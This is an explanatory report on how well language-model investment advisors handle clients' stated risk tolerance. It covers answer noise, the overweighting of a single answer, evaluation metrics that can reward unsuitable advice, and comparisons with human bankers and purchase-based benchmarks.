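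Rewriting the prompt made little difference. The swing stayed between about 12 and 21 points when Bakshi and colleagues told the models to act in the client's best interest, had the client describe herself in the first person, or asked for a split between shares, bonds and cash. In the European data, changing only the 0–10 rating also moved the advice by 11 to 18 points. In another test, each of 100 households received every possible rating from 0 to 10 with its other details fixed. The recommended allocation to shares was 48 to 72 points higher at a rating of 10 than at 0, depending on the model. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth.

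In the US panel, the actual shareholdings of families whose risk answers were one level apart differed by about 10 percentage points, while the models moved their advice by 20 to 29 points per level. Bakshi and colleagues put little weight on this comparison, because families often neglect their portfolios and some of the difference may be good advice. They also don't argue that the models are worse than human advisors. Anyone who ties a portfolio tightly to one answer will carry the noise in that answer into the portfolio, and Ross and Lo also found that stated risk tolerance dominates the models' allocations.

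### How much one answer should count

If a client's answer about risk carries any information about them, the advice should respond to it. How strongly it should respond depends on how much of the answer is noise. Classical test theory gives a way to work this out by treating the answer as the true value plus noise.

Suppose people answer the same risk question twice, their true risk tolerance doesn't change, and the noise in their two answers is unrelated. Each person's answers then share only that person's true risk tolerance, so the retest correlation equals the share of the variance in answers that comes from real differences between people. This share is the reliability, written ρ.

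An advisor also knows the client's age, education, income and wealth, which allow a rough guess at her risk tolerance before she answers. The best linear estimate starts at that guess and moves part of the way towards her answer:

estimate = guess from the facts + w × (answer − guess from the facts)

w = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variance in answers that the facts predict. In the US panel ρ is 0.47 and R² is 0.21, so w is 0.26 / 0.79, or 0.33.

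If the total variance of the answers is scaled to 100, true risk tolerance accounts for 47 and noise for 53. The facts predict 21, all of it from true risk tolerance, because noise is assumed to be unrelated to the facts. That leaves 26 from true risk tolerance and 53 from noise that the facts don't predict. So when an answer differs from what the facts suggest, only 26/79 of the difference, or about a third, can be expected to reflect true risk tolerance.

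If a client's facts suggest level 2 on the four-level scale but she answers 3, the advisor should treat her as a 2.33. If she answers 2 the next time, the estimate falls by a third of a level, and a model that normally shifts 28 points per level would shift about 9 points.

If there are no useful facts, R² is zero and w equals the reliability. The best an advisor can do then is pull everyone's answer towards the average, which makes the advice steadier but less personal.

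### How excessive the swings are

To say that the models overreact, Bakshi and colleagues also needed to know how each model would respond to a household's risk tolerance if it knew that tolerance exactly. They approximated this by asking about the first 200 households again, adding a line that said the answers were very reliable. Five models reacted almost as strongly without the line as with it. Without the line, Claude Haiku 5.5 kept 89% of its response and Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 77%, whereas the formula would keep 33%. By this standard, the models' swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times too large.

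That range depends more on the reliability estimate than on the models. A model that takes every answer at face value will have a ratio close to 1 / 0.33, or 3, whatever its advice is like. The experiment adds evidence that most of the models take answers at face value.

The calculation depends on five assumptions. First, the client's answer consists of true risk tolerance plus noise that is unrelated to that tolerance. Second, the noise is also unrelated to the client's other facts. Third, each model's advice changes linearly with the answer and the facts. Fourth, the retest correlation measures reliability. Fifth, a model's response when told that the answer is very reliable is its full response to risk tolerance.

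The crisis gives reason to doubt the assumption about the retest correlation. If some people really did change, the US figure understates the reliability of the answer, and it was right for their advice to change too. Bakshi and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with higher values. The weights below come from the formula with R² kept at 0.21.

| Assumed reliability | Weight on the answer | Observed swing ÷ justified swing |
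|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (US panel) | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 |
| 0.57 (Basel–Berlin rating) | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 0.68 (average for self-reports in the same study) | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

Bakshi and colleagues know of no single question with a retest correlation as high as 0.8. Even with a correlation of 0.8, six of the models would still overreact, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratio of 1.08 is too close to 1 to show overreaction. If short-term reliability is between 0.57 and 0.68, noise explains 60% to 80% of the variance in the changes between 2007 and 2009.

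The assumption about the added line is harder to test. If a model still discounts the answer internally despite the line, the ratios are too high. If the line makes the model rely on the answer more than it otherwise would, they are too low. Linearity fails near the top of the 0–10 scale, where the models' advice flattens out. The four statements in the US panel are not evenly spaced either, but treating them as rough divisions of a continuous scale only lowers the range to 2.0–2.7.

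The noise in risk answers may also depend on recent market moves. Ross and Lo note that investors tend to overstate their risk tolerance when prices have been rising and understate it after losses. An advisor that follows their answers closely would move investors into shares after a rise and out after a fall. The average answer changed little after 2008, which suggests that this effect was weak in the panel, though it could still matter for individual clients.

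### A test that rewards the less accurate advisor

Developers often test an advisor by giving it invented clients with different risk answers and checking that the advice changes. This can catch a system that recommends the same portfolio to everyone. But each invented client answers only once, so the test cannot show what happens when a real client answers differently on another day. If the test also gives higher scores for larger changes in advice, it rewards systems for letting random variation in a client's answers change the portfolio.

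The variance figures from the US panel show how badly a score based on the stated answer can mislead. Consider three simple advisors. One takes each client's answer literally, another ignores it and guesses her risk tolerance from her age, education, income and wealth, and a third combines the two with the weight of 0.33. Their average squared errors, with the variance of the answers again set at 100, are:

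| Advisor's estimate of risk tolerance | Error against the stated answer | Error against true risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, taken literally | 0 | 53 |
| Guess from the facts alone | 79 | 26 |
| Weighted combination | 35 | 17 |

An evaluator who scores alignment against the stated answer will give the literal advisor full marks. Under the assumptions above, though, it is the worst of the three at estimating what clients really want. Even the advisor that never asks about risk does better on average. Repeating the evaluation on a second day would not reveal the problem, because the literal advisor would match each client's new answer just as perfectly.

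With R² at 0.21, the literal advisor has a smaller error than the guess from the facts once the answer's reliability passes about 0.6, close to the 0.61 that Bagaïni and colleagues estimated for self-reported attitudes. The weighted combination always has the smallest error of the three, though its advantage shrinks as the answer becomes more reliable. These results are not a reason to stop asking clients about risk.

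Bakshi and colleagues recommend adding a same-person audit, in which a company pairs each test profile with a second answer from the same person and reports how much the advice changes. The company can use public data or data from its own returning clients. The main audit and its checks took 47,264 model requests and cost about $98, so money is not much of an obstacle. Current suitability rules require firms to collect reliable information about clients, but they don't clearly require such a test.

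A low swing is easy to fake, because an advisor that puts everyone in 40% shares has a swing of zero. The audit therefore also divides the swing by the spread, which is the standard deviation of the advice across different clients. For the 800 households, this ratio was between 0.43 and 0.52. A company could still tune its system to the answers in the public panel without improving it for its own clients, so Bakshi and colleagues advise against a fixed test set.

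### Younger clients get the least stable advice

Averaged over the seven models, the swing was 20 points for clients under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. This is partly because younger people changed their answers more often (53% of eligible households, against 34%) and partly because the models reacted more strongly when they did. In the test with every rating from 0 to 10, one extra point on the scale raised the recommended share by 8.4 points for clients under 40 and 5.2 for the oldest group. The models effectively cap shares for older clients, recommending about 55% even at a rating of 10, compared with 85% for younger clients.

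Recommending more shares to younger clients is easy to defend, since they have longer to recover from losses. Advice that changes twice as much is harder to justify if their preferences have stayed the same. But some of them may really have changed their minds. Bagaïni and colleagues found that self-reported risk attitudes are most stable in middle age, which could reflect either noisier answers or more real change among the young.

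Less wealthy households also had larger swings, at 17 points for the bottom third by net worth and 11 for the top third. Controlling for age, income and education removes most of this gap. The poorer households were younger, and more of their changed answers involved the most cautious statement, where the advice drops to almost no shares. The audit left out households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so it cannot show how the models treat people with very little money.

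### Warning the model about noise

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that risk answers are unstable. Bakshi and colleagues added a line to the prompt explaining that about four in ten people choose a different statement when they answer again a couple of years later. The swing fell by 4 to 9 points for six of the models but hardly changed for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The warning also changed the advice. Clients who had refused all financial risk were now told to hold an average of 22% of their assets in shares, up from 4%, while clients who had chosen either of the two boldest statements were told to hold 6 to 8 percentage points less than before. A cautious client with $37,000 would be told to hold about $8,100 in shares instead of $1,500. If shares then fell by 39%, as they did in 2008, she would lose about $3,200 rather than $600.

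The formula would also have moved these clients upwards, towards what their own facts predict. The models mostly gave more weight to age and moved everyone towards a generic middle portfolio. As a result, six of the models recommended 3 to 9 points more in shares on average, compared with about 2 points more under the formula. A company that wants to discount an answer would do better to calculate the estimate in its own software, where staff can check it, and pass the result to the model.

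The warning was even less useful in the European profiles, which contained little apart from the risk rating. It reduced the swing for most models, but it also made the advice more similar across profiles, so the ratio of swing to spread did not fall for any model. The formula predicts roughly this result, because without other facts a model can only replace a noisy answer with a generic one. With the warning, Claude Haiku 5.5 recommended an average of 16 points more in shares.

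### Asking more questions

Averaging several answers should work better, provided their errors are independent. If an advisor adds up the answers to k equally good questions, the part due to true risk tolerance grows in proportion to k, and its variance in proportion to k². The errors partly cancel, so their variance grows only in proportion to k. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of k questions = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

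If one question has a reliability of 0.47, averaging three raises it to 1.41 / 1.94, or 0.73, and averaging five raises it to 0.82. With three questions, the noise in the average falls from 53 to about 18, which makes the advice steadier, and the weight on the client's own answers rises from 0.33 to about 0.6.

Asking three questions in one sitting may achieve less than this. If a client is in a reckless mood, or has just read that the market is booming, all three answers may be too high, and averaging won't remove their shared error. Averaging answers from different days would remove more of it. Bakshi and colleagues suggest keeping returning clients' answers and averaging them, though an old answer becomes less relevant if the client really has changed.

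Nobody has yet tested this remedy on the seven models with a validated questionnaire. Bakshi and colleagues did add three everyday questions from the Basel–Berlin study, about how likely the person was to put part of their income into a growth fund, a conservative stock or government bonds. The swing fell for most models, but so did the differences between clients, and the ratio of the two did not measurably change for six of the seven. The advice also became more cautious, with 6 to 12 points less in shares on average. The Spearman–Brown formula requires repeated measurements of the same attitude, and these questions don't provide them because they are about particular products.

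Researchers have built repeated questioning into their models of automated advisors. In *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2019), the advisor keeps a history of the client's statements about risk and allows for biases that may distort them. The system in *PreFER* (2026) shows the client a proposed strategy and treats any complaint as her true preference plus an error. It revises its estimate and tries again until she accepts or a stopping rule ends the process. The same approach could work in a chat, although a client may accept a proposal because she is tired of the questions.

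### Asking what the client meant

A human advisor who noticed that a client's answer had changed would probably ask why. Bakshi and colleagues tested how models respond to the client's reason, using 200 households and fixing their prompts, success criteria and analysis in advance. Each model saw the client's previous answer and today's, which in most of the test was one level higher or lower. In one version, the client then explained that she had misunderstood the statements and that her old answer still held. In another, she confirmed that she had deliberately changed her mind. Good advice should change only in the second version.

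| What the model did | Unwanted movement after a mistake | Movement after a confirmed change |
|---|---|---|
| Advised at once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Advised with the warning about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Asked a clarifying question first | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning halves both numbers because it gives the model no way to tell the two clients apart. After the clarifying question, the models almost ignored the mistakes and responded slightly more to the confirmed changes. For the 58 most cautious clients, whose earlier answer was to take no risk at all, the unwanted movement fell from 40 points to less than 1. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well, so the improvement comes from the extra information rather than the conversation.

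However, the replies were scripted and very clear. The client states outright that she misunderstood and that her old answer still holds, so the result mainly shows that models can follow such a statement. Bakshi and colleagues call it a best case. Their question also offered a third explanation, that the client was uncertain, but none of the scripted clients chose it, and real clients might choose it often. The experiment supplied the model with the question, whereas a deployed advisor would have to notice the change and decide to ask.

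A clarifying question that shows a client her old answer beside the new one can introduce an error, because she may go back to the old answer to appear consistent. This would inflate the retest correlation and make her answers look more reliable in the company's records, even though they wouldn't describe her any better. Companies could check for this by asking some clients again without showing them their earlier answers.

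### Correcting an answer or overriding the client

Adjusting clients' risk answers towards what the facts about them predict makes the answers more accurate on average, but it may make an individual client's answer less accurate. A woman who says that she wants no financial risk may have misread the question, or she may be completely sure because she watched her parents lose their savings. Moving her to 22% in shares corrects a mistake in the first case but overrides her in the second, and neither she nor the advisor can tell from a single answer that she has been overridden.

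People have more authority over some facts about themselves than over others. A client can be wrong about whether she could afford to lose £10,000, and an AI advisor that can see her accounts may know better. But how much risk she is willing to take is for her to decide. If the advisor treats her answer as a noisy measurement of something it can estimate from her age and income, it weakens her authority over that decision, even when the estimate is statistically sound.

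Still, taking every answer literally doesn't fully respect her either. If she picks the third statement today but would have picked the second yesterday, a portfolio built on the third reflects the day she was asked as much as it reflects her. Bakshi and colleagues therefore prefer remedies that gather more information from the client, such as further questions or a record of earlier answers. If an advisor does discount an answer, it should tell her so and let her object.

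Limiting risk because of a client's circumstances is less of a problem, since the advisor doesn't have to doubt her answer. The flat buyer's advisor can fully accept her answer of 7 and still recommend cash.

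## Advice that follows one answer and neglects the rest of the client

An advisor will recommend cash to the flat buyer only if it gives more weight to her one-year deadline than to her answer of 7. Ross and Lo tested whether language models weigh a client's circumstances this way, and found that the client's stated risk tolerance largely determined how much the models put into shares, while age, income and time horizon mattered much less. They call this heuristic collapse, where a decision that should depend on many facts depends on only one or two. It is hard to spot in a single conversation, where the advice can be fluent and plausible, so Ross and Lo compared the advice given to many clients.

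### A thousand invented clients

Among real people, age, income and savings tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects a recommendation. Ross and Lo avoided this problem by inventing 1,000 clients with Latin hypercube sampling, a method that spreads each trait evenly over its range and combines the traits almost at random. The correlations between age, income and savings were all below 0.07. Each profile also included the client's debts, dependents, marital status, education, investment experience, time horizon and risk tolerance, which had four levels from conservative to aggressive.

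Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions, Mini and Nano) received every profile with a menu of 20 products. These included savings accounts, government bonds, index funds, cryptocurrency and a college savings plan. The models chose products, assigned percentages that added up to 100, and explained their choices.

Ross and Lo then trained a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict each language model's allocations from the clients' traits. For each asset class, they tried a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and ridge regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each trait. They kept whichever predicted better for clients left out of its training. The weights a surrogate gives to the traits show roughly what the language model's advice depends on, but only if the surrogate predicts the allocations well.

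The last step condenses the weights into one number. Ross and Lo scaled them into shares that add up to 1, then squared the shares and added them:

concentration index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Economists use the same formula to measure whether a few firms dominate a market. Suppose risk tolerance has a share of 0.88 and four other traits have 0.03 each. The index is 0.88² + 4 × 0.03², or about 0.78. If all five traits had a share of 0.2, it would be 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, the lowest possible value for five traits. An advisor that used only one trait would get 1.

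### How much weight the stated answer carries

For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, the index was 0.78, and the surrogate explained 88% of the variation between clients. Ross and Lo put risk tolerance's share of the weight at 57% to 88% across most models, though their detailed results include slightly lower figures. In allocations to shares, risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the weight in GPT-4o, 69% in GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% in GPT-5.4 and 54% in GPT-5.4 Mini. The newer models used more of the client's profile, but risk tolerance still outweighed everything else combined.

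A high index isn't always a fault. GPT-4o also scored 0.70 for tax-advantaged accounts, where the dominant trait was whether the client wanted to pay for education. The menu includes a college savings plan meant for that purpose, so it makes sense to weight this trait heavily. The index measures only how concentrated the weights are, so an evaluator still has to decide whether the dominant trait should carry that much weight.

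For shares, we can roughly estimate a suitable advisor's weights. Suppose the advisor always recommends the lower of the client's risk tolerance and risk capacity, and that these two limits vary equally and independently across clients. By symmetry, each would carry half the weight. By that standard, GPT-4o's 88% is far too high and GPT-5.4's 55% is about right. GPT-5.4's advice could still have been bad, because the other 45% could have gone to the wrong traits or moved the advice in the wrong direction. Giving every trait equal weight would be a poor target, because marital status would count as much as the time horizon.

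### Full marks for unsuitable advice

An alignment score based on the client's stated answer would miss this problem and could make it worse. Suppose clients' risk tolerance and risk capacity are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to each other. One advisor sets the portfolio's risk equal to the client's stated tolerance, and another sets it to the lower of tolerance and capacity. An evaluator scores both advisors by correlating portfolio risk with stated tolerance.

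| Advisor | Alignment score | Clients given more risk than they can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the stated tolerance | 1.00 | 50% |
| Follows the lower limit | 0.61 | 0% |

The 0.61 is the covariance, 1/24, divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which are 1/12 for stated tolerance and 1/18 for recommended risk. The first advisor gets a perfect score although it gives half of its clients too much risk, by an average of a third of the scale. The second scores lower because it recommends less risk to clients whose capacity is below their stated tolerance. Training a system to raise this score would train it to disregard capacity, even if nobody at the company intended that.

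Bakshi and colleagues found that clients' stated risk tolerance is unstable, which makes advice that matches it perfectly even less useful. But better questions about risk tolerance would not fix advice that neglects the rest of the client, because the table shows this fault even when every answer is assumed to be accurate.

### Explanations that improve while portfolios converge

An AI advisor in use today could probably search the web, so Ross and Lo repeated the test with a search tool. The models almost never used the tool when it was merely available or when they were encouraged to use it, so the researchers required them to look up interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions. The researchers also measured how much different clients' portfolios overlapped, from 0 (no products in common) to 1 (identical portfolios).

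| Model | Weight of risk tolerance for shares, without search → with search | Overlap between clients' portfolios, without search → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% → 81% | 0.26 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% → 63% | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% → 51% | 0.36 → 0.43 |

Search slightly reduced the weight of risk tolerance in three models and raised it in GPT-5.4 Mini. The effect was larger for GPT-4o's allocation to cash, where the concentration index fell by 65%. Ross and Lo also report that GPT-4o's index for stocks rose by 16%, but this looks like a sign error. If the largest share is 0.81, the index can't exceed 0.69, which is below the original 0.78. A 16% fall would give 0.66, which is consistent with a largest share of 0.81.

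All four models spread clients' money more widely after searching, but the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios. Wider diversification explains some of this similarity, because two clients who each hold a little of everything will overlap a lot. It can't explain all of it, since GPT-4o's diversification improved the most and its overlap did not change.

Two LLM judges compared each model's written explanations with and without search for 100 clients. When asked which was more relevant to the client's profile, they preferred GPT-5.4 Nano's explanation with search in 87% of comparisons. For GPT-5.4, they preferred the explanation with search in 37% of comparisons and the one without in 3%, and the rest were ties. An evaluator who read only the explanations would conclude that search had made the advice more personal, although the portfolios had become more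 alike. GPT-4o's explanations mostly got worse with search.

The judges agreed with each other only moderately, but more consistent judges would also have missed the convergence, because they saw only one client at a time. An explanation can mention the client's age, debts and deadline even when the percentages beside it depend almost entirely on a single answer.

### Comparing chatbots with bankers

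Human advisors provide another, less strict standard. *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?* (Hens and Nordlie, 2024) used ten written client cases describing finances, goals, knowledge and attitudes to risk. Between 47 and 49 bankers at one Swiss bank had rated each client from 1 (lowest possibility to take risk) to 5 (highest). ChatGPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, each rated the same clients 16 times in autumn 2023.

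For about half of the clients, the chatbots' scores did not differ significantly from the bankers'. In the most striking exception, both chatbots gave a client an average score of 4.4, while the bankers' average was 3.2. Ratings varied much more between bankers than between runs of either chatbot. For two clients, the bankers' ratings covered the whole scale from 1 to 5. Each banker rated a client only once, so the study can't show whether individual bankers were inconsistent or held different views.

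To judge whether the differences mattered, Hens and Nordlie converted each score into a share of the portfolio held in equities, from 0% for a score of 1 to 100% for a 5. They assumed that the bankers' average was right and calculated what a client would lose from a different allocation:

loss = ½ × risk aversion × variance of returns × (difference in equity share)²

The paper assumes that equities have a volatility of 20%, or a variance of 0.04. If the bankers' average score is 3, the right equity share is 50%, which under the paper's assumptions implies a risk aversion of 2.5. A chatbot that gives a 4 recommends 75%, and the loss is ½ × 2.5 × 0.04 × 0.25², or about 0.31 percentage points of return. If the score is only half a point too high, the loss is 0.08 points. The median loss across clients was 0.11 points for ChatGPT and 0.12 for Bard, while advice in Swiss private banking typically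 costs about 1%. When a chatbot got a profile badly wrong, the loss averaged 0.87 points, and in one case Bard's reached 3.12.

The same formula penalizes individual bankers heavily. The client in this example would lose 1.25 points if a banker gave her a 5, four times what she loses from the chatbot's 4. The average of nearly 50 bankers is a steadier reference than any one of them, but a client normally sees only one banker. The average can also contain an error that all the bankers share.

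Hens and Nordlie were less impressed by the chatbots' reasons. The explanations relied on general principles, such as that young people should take more risk, and often missed the client's particular circumstances. Bard also made up facts, including a student's supposed willingness to buy cryptocurrencies. Hens and Nordlie recommend chatbots as a second opinion for bankers rather than as replacements.

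### More responsive to answers, less to circumstances

Two larger comparisons with human advisors seem to contradict each other. In *Financial advice behavior* (2025), Baeckström and Matkovskyy asked 190 professional advisors to choose one of seven portfolios for each of ten fictional wealthy clients. The published version compares the advisors with nine language models. According to King's College London's summary of the results, *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the professionals did and responded less to differences in clients' circumstances.

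In *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked 424 independent advisors and 450 members of the public in Germany how much fictional clients should put into risky assets. The same group added language models in a later paper, and *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models were "far more sensitive to risk preferences" than the people. The models' advice also contained a lot of randomness.

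The two results are consistent if the models follow a stated preference closely but make less use of the client's circumstances. The German profiles listed risk tolerance as one of 14 characteristics, so a model could simply follow it. Baeckström and Matkovskyy described each client's age, wealth, income, experience and lifestyle, and the advisors had to judge the client's attitudes from that description. Heuristic collapse would produce this pattern, but the studies used different models and neither set out to test for it.

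The German professionals seem to have considered more of the profile. When Rumpf and colleagues asked them which characteristics applied to their decision, 75% ticked age, 71% income, 69% risk tolerance and 64% the amount to be invested. Ticking a box doesn't show how much a characteristic counted, but the professionals' recommendations did vary with clients' wealth, debt, age and experience, broadly as portfolio theory suggests.

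Human advisors also distort advice, by projecting their own preferences onto clients. In Baeckström and Matkovskyy's experiment, advisors who held more shares themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. Rumpf and colleagues found the same tendency and cite Canadian research by Foerster and colleagues (2017), in which the advisor's identity explained one and a half times as much of the variation as all client characteristics combined. A client's portfolio may therefore depend more on which advisor she sees than on her own characteristics, so matching human practice would be a low standard for an AI advisor.

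Fees also complicate the comparison. In the published study, the most cautious AI system turned £100,000 into an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, while the average human recommendation produced £230,700. A typical annual fee of 1% reduces the human figure to £190,300. The cautious system would have been right for the flat buyer however much lower its returns were, but for a wealthy client with 20 years to invest, an overly cautious portfolio can be as unsuitable as a reckless one.

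### When the client never states a tolerance

Many people will ask a chatbot about investing without mentioning their attitude to risk. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) give some evidence of what the models then assume. They told three models to answer as an individual investor and gave each one a questionnaire from the brokerage Charles Schwab 100 times. GPT-4o's risk score averaged 24.7, which the questionnaire classes as moderately aggressive. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 20.0 and Llama 3.1 averaged 19.7, both classed as moderate. Gemini's answers hardly varied between runs, while GPT-4o's varied the most.

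All three models assumed a long time horizon. Only one of the 300 completed questionnaires gave a horizon of less than three years. If a model advises clients on the same assumption, its advice is unlikely to account for the flat buyer's deadline unless she mentions it.

GPT-4o's scores averaged 11 when Cho and colleagues described the investor as risk-averse and 39 when they described the investor as risk-seeking. Changing only the investor's wealth, from below average to above average, raised the average score from 13 to 30, so GPT-4o does connect wealth with risk when it has no other information. But when the profile stated a risk tolerance, that tolerance carried 88% of GPT-4o's weight for shares. The comparison is indirect, since playing an investor is different from advising one, but it suggests that GPT-4o gives less weight to facts it would otherwise use when a client's risk tolerance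 is stated.

### One pattern of advice, several verdicts

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) give the most favourable assessment in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They collected portfolios from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and concluded that the models can generally give suitable advice, and that the portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. Larger models responded more to the investor's characteristics than smaller ones did.

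According to Ross and Lo, this study found the same dependence on stated risk tolerance as theirs and treated it as broadly appropriate. Modern portfolio theory gives grounds for that view. In its simplest form, every investor should hold the same mix of risky assets, and the share of wealth to put into that mix is:

risky share = (expected return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

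With Hens and Nordlie's figures of 7% for the expected return, 2% for the safe return and 20% for volatility, this comes to 1.25 divided by risk aversion. Someone with a risk aversion of 2.5 should hold 50% in shares, and someone twice as averse should hold 25%. The formula does not include age, income or time horizon. A model that considers only risk tolerance is correct by this standard, provided that the client's answer measures her risk aversion accurately, but it fails the standard of suitability.

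The choice of test clients also limits which faults a test can detect. Fieberg and colleagues' profiles differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience. If the time horizon stayed the same throughout, their test could not have shown that a model neglected it. *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (2023), an earlier paper by Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, called GPT-4's portfolios suitable but "rather insensitive to the investment horizon", which would be the decisive fault for the flat buyer.

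Choukhmane and colleagues used life cycle theory, which takes age, earnings, job loss and retirement into account. They had about 1,000 Americans write their own requests for advice, then simulated people following GPT-5.2's replies throughout their lives. In the simulation, virtually everyone had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, and the share of their money in equities declined after 45. For most respondents, this would be an improvement on what they were doing. But the advice also led to sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even for people with enough savings to avoid them.

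The decline in shares with age does not rule out heuristic collapse. Older people may write more cautious requests, and a model that responded only to the caution would still recommend fewer shares to them. Ross and Lo could separate the effects of age and caution because their clients' traits were nearly unrelated.

| Study | What the researchers compared the advice with | Verdict on the models |
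|---|---|---|
| Ross and Lo | The range of facts that suitability rules require | Too dependent on one answer |
| Fieberg and colleagues | Investors' characteristics and managed portfolios | Generally suitable |
| Hens and Nordlie | The average rating by bankers | Close on average, with weak explanations |
| Baeckström and Matkovskyy | Professional advisors' choices for the same clients | Mostly too cautious |
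| Choukhmane and colleagues | Life cycle theory and people's current behaviour | Better than what most people do now |

The same advice from a single model could earn all five verdicts. Only the standard in the first row requires the advisor to consider how much the client can afford to lose, so a company has not yet shown that its system is suitable if its only evidence is that the system agrees with bankers or matches a benchmark.

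### How far the finding reaches

Some of Ross and Lo's invented clients are implausible. Their ages run from 25 to 75, and time horizons of 1–5, 5–15, 15–30 and more than 30 years are equally common. If the horizons are spread evenly across ages, about a quarter of the 75-year-olds are investing until they are at least 105. It may be sensible for a model to give such a horizon little weight. The US panel also showed that real clients' stated tolerance carries some information about their circumstances, so advice that follows this answer would neglect those circumstances somewhat less than it does for invented clients. Ross and Lo call for a test on realistic profiles.

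They also tested only OpenAI's models. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), from researchers at Bond University in Australia, tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, again with 1,000 profiles whose traits were nearly unrelated. Each model chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares. Risk tolerance and time horizon influenced the choice most, while the client's goal and income had smaller but clear effects. This is better news for the flat buyer, but the profiles were short, tidy lists and there were only three portfolios, so the horizon may have been easier to use than it would be in a long conversation.

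The advice was stable, with 83% to 92% of clients getting the same portfolio all five times they appeared. But the three models agreed on only 73% of clients. For a 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, a 30-year horizon and an income of $300,000, the estimated chance of getting the riskiest portfolio was 4% with GPT 5.5, 17% with Claude and 37% with Gemini. Evidence that one model's advice is well aligned is therefore only weak evidence that another's is.

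Claude also gave women slightly riskier portfolios than men with identical profiles. Choukhmane and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-5.2 recommended slightly fewer shares when they labelled the same request as a woman's. Gender should not affect the advice, but if a model began to use it, the model's concentration index would normally fall, and the model would appear to take more of the client's profile into account.

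The index also depends on the surrogate. Suppose that differences in risk tolerance typically move a model's allocation to stocks by 15 percentage points, and differences in time horizon move it by 5. Ridge regression compares the sizes of these effects, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an index of 0.63. A random forest compares how much each trait reduces the squared prediction error, roughly 225 against 25, which gives shares of 0.90 and 0.10 and an index of 0.82 for the same advice. Because Ross and Lo chose the surrogate separately for each model and asset class, some of the differences between their indices could come from this choice.

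Squaring also makes minor traits look less important than they are. If the weights come from a random forest, a trait with a weight of 3%, compared with 88% for risk tolerance, still moves the allocation about a fifth as far as risk tolerance does (the square root of 3/88 is 0.18). It is fair to call that "neglect" when the trait is a deadline twelve months away, but the trait still has some effect. A company could report this effect directly by changing only a client's horizon and stating how many percentage points of the portfolio move out of stocks.

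## Matching what users choose or what would serve them: the Conv-FinRe benchmark

Ross and Lo's clients were invented and had no purchase history. With real clients, an evaluator can score an advisor by how often it recommends what a client goes on to buy, which is how developers usually test film and shopping recommenders. Purchase records are cheap to collect and involve real money, and evaluators don't have to ask clients how they feel about risk. But purchases include clients' mistakes, so *Conv-FinRe*, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, scores language models on how well their recommendations match both what clients bought and a formula's estimate of what would have served them.

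### Good predictions of bad purchases

Sanz-Cruzado, Droukas and McCreadie (2024), in *FAR-Trans*, used the transactions of 29,090 customers of a large European bank to compare 11 ways of recommending investments. They calculated the average monthly return on each method's top ten recommendations over the following six months. They also calculated nDCG, a ranking score of up to 1 that is higher when the assets customers go on to buy are nearer the top of the list.

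| Recommendations based on | Match with later purchases (nDCG) | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in customers' purchases (LightGCN, a neural network) | 0.34 | 0.04% |
| The most popular assets | 0.27 | 0.06% |
| Purchases by customers with similar histories | 0.16 | 1.19% |
| Past prices (random forest) | 0.02 | 2.59% |
| *Customers' own average* | – | 0.18% |
| *All assets in equal amounts* | – | 0.79% |

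A bank that chose the advisor that best predicted purchases would have picked LightGCN, whose recommendations earned less than customers earned on their own. The third row shows that recommendations can match purchases fairly well and also earn a good return. In *Impact of Expert-Following Strategies in Financial Asset Recommendation*, Unno, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) also achieved both, using the same data, by recommending what the most successful 5% of investors had bought. These recommendations returned 24.6% over six months, against 8.0% for the market average, and matched purchases almost as well as a list of popular assets did.

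However, Unno and colleagues assumed that trading was free, and their method earned only about a third of the market average's return per unit of risk. Neither study scored whether recommendations suited customers' risk profiles, although the bank's data include them. A high return is no better evidence of suitability than a matched purchase.

In *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's behaviour, from normative preferences, the person's actual interests. They identify five conditions under which the two tend to differ: the person accepts a default, the decision is complicated, the person has little experience of it, someone is marketing the product, or the consequences come later. Investing often meets all five. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement savings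 plan within six months when they had to sign up themselves. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, 86% to 96% were in the plan. The enrolment method probably didn't change whether so many people wanted to save, so enrolment is weak evidence of what any of them wanted.

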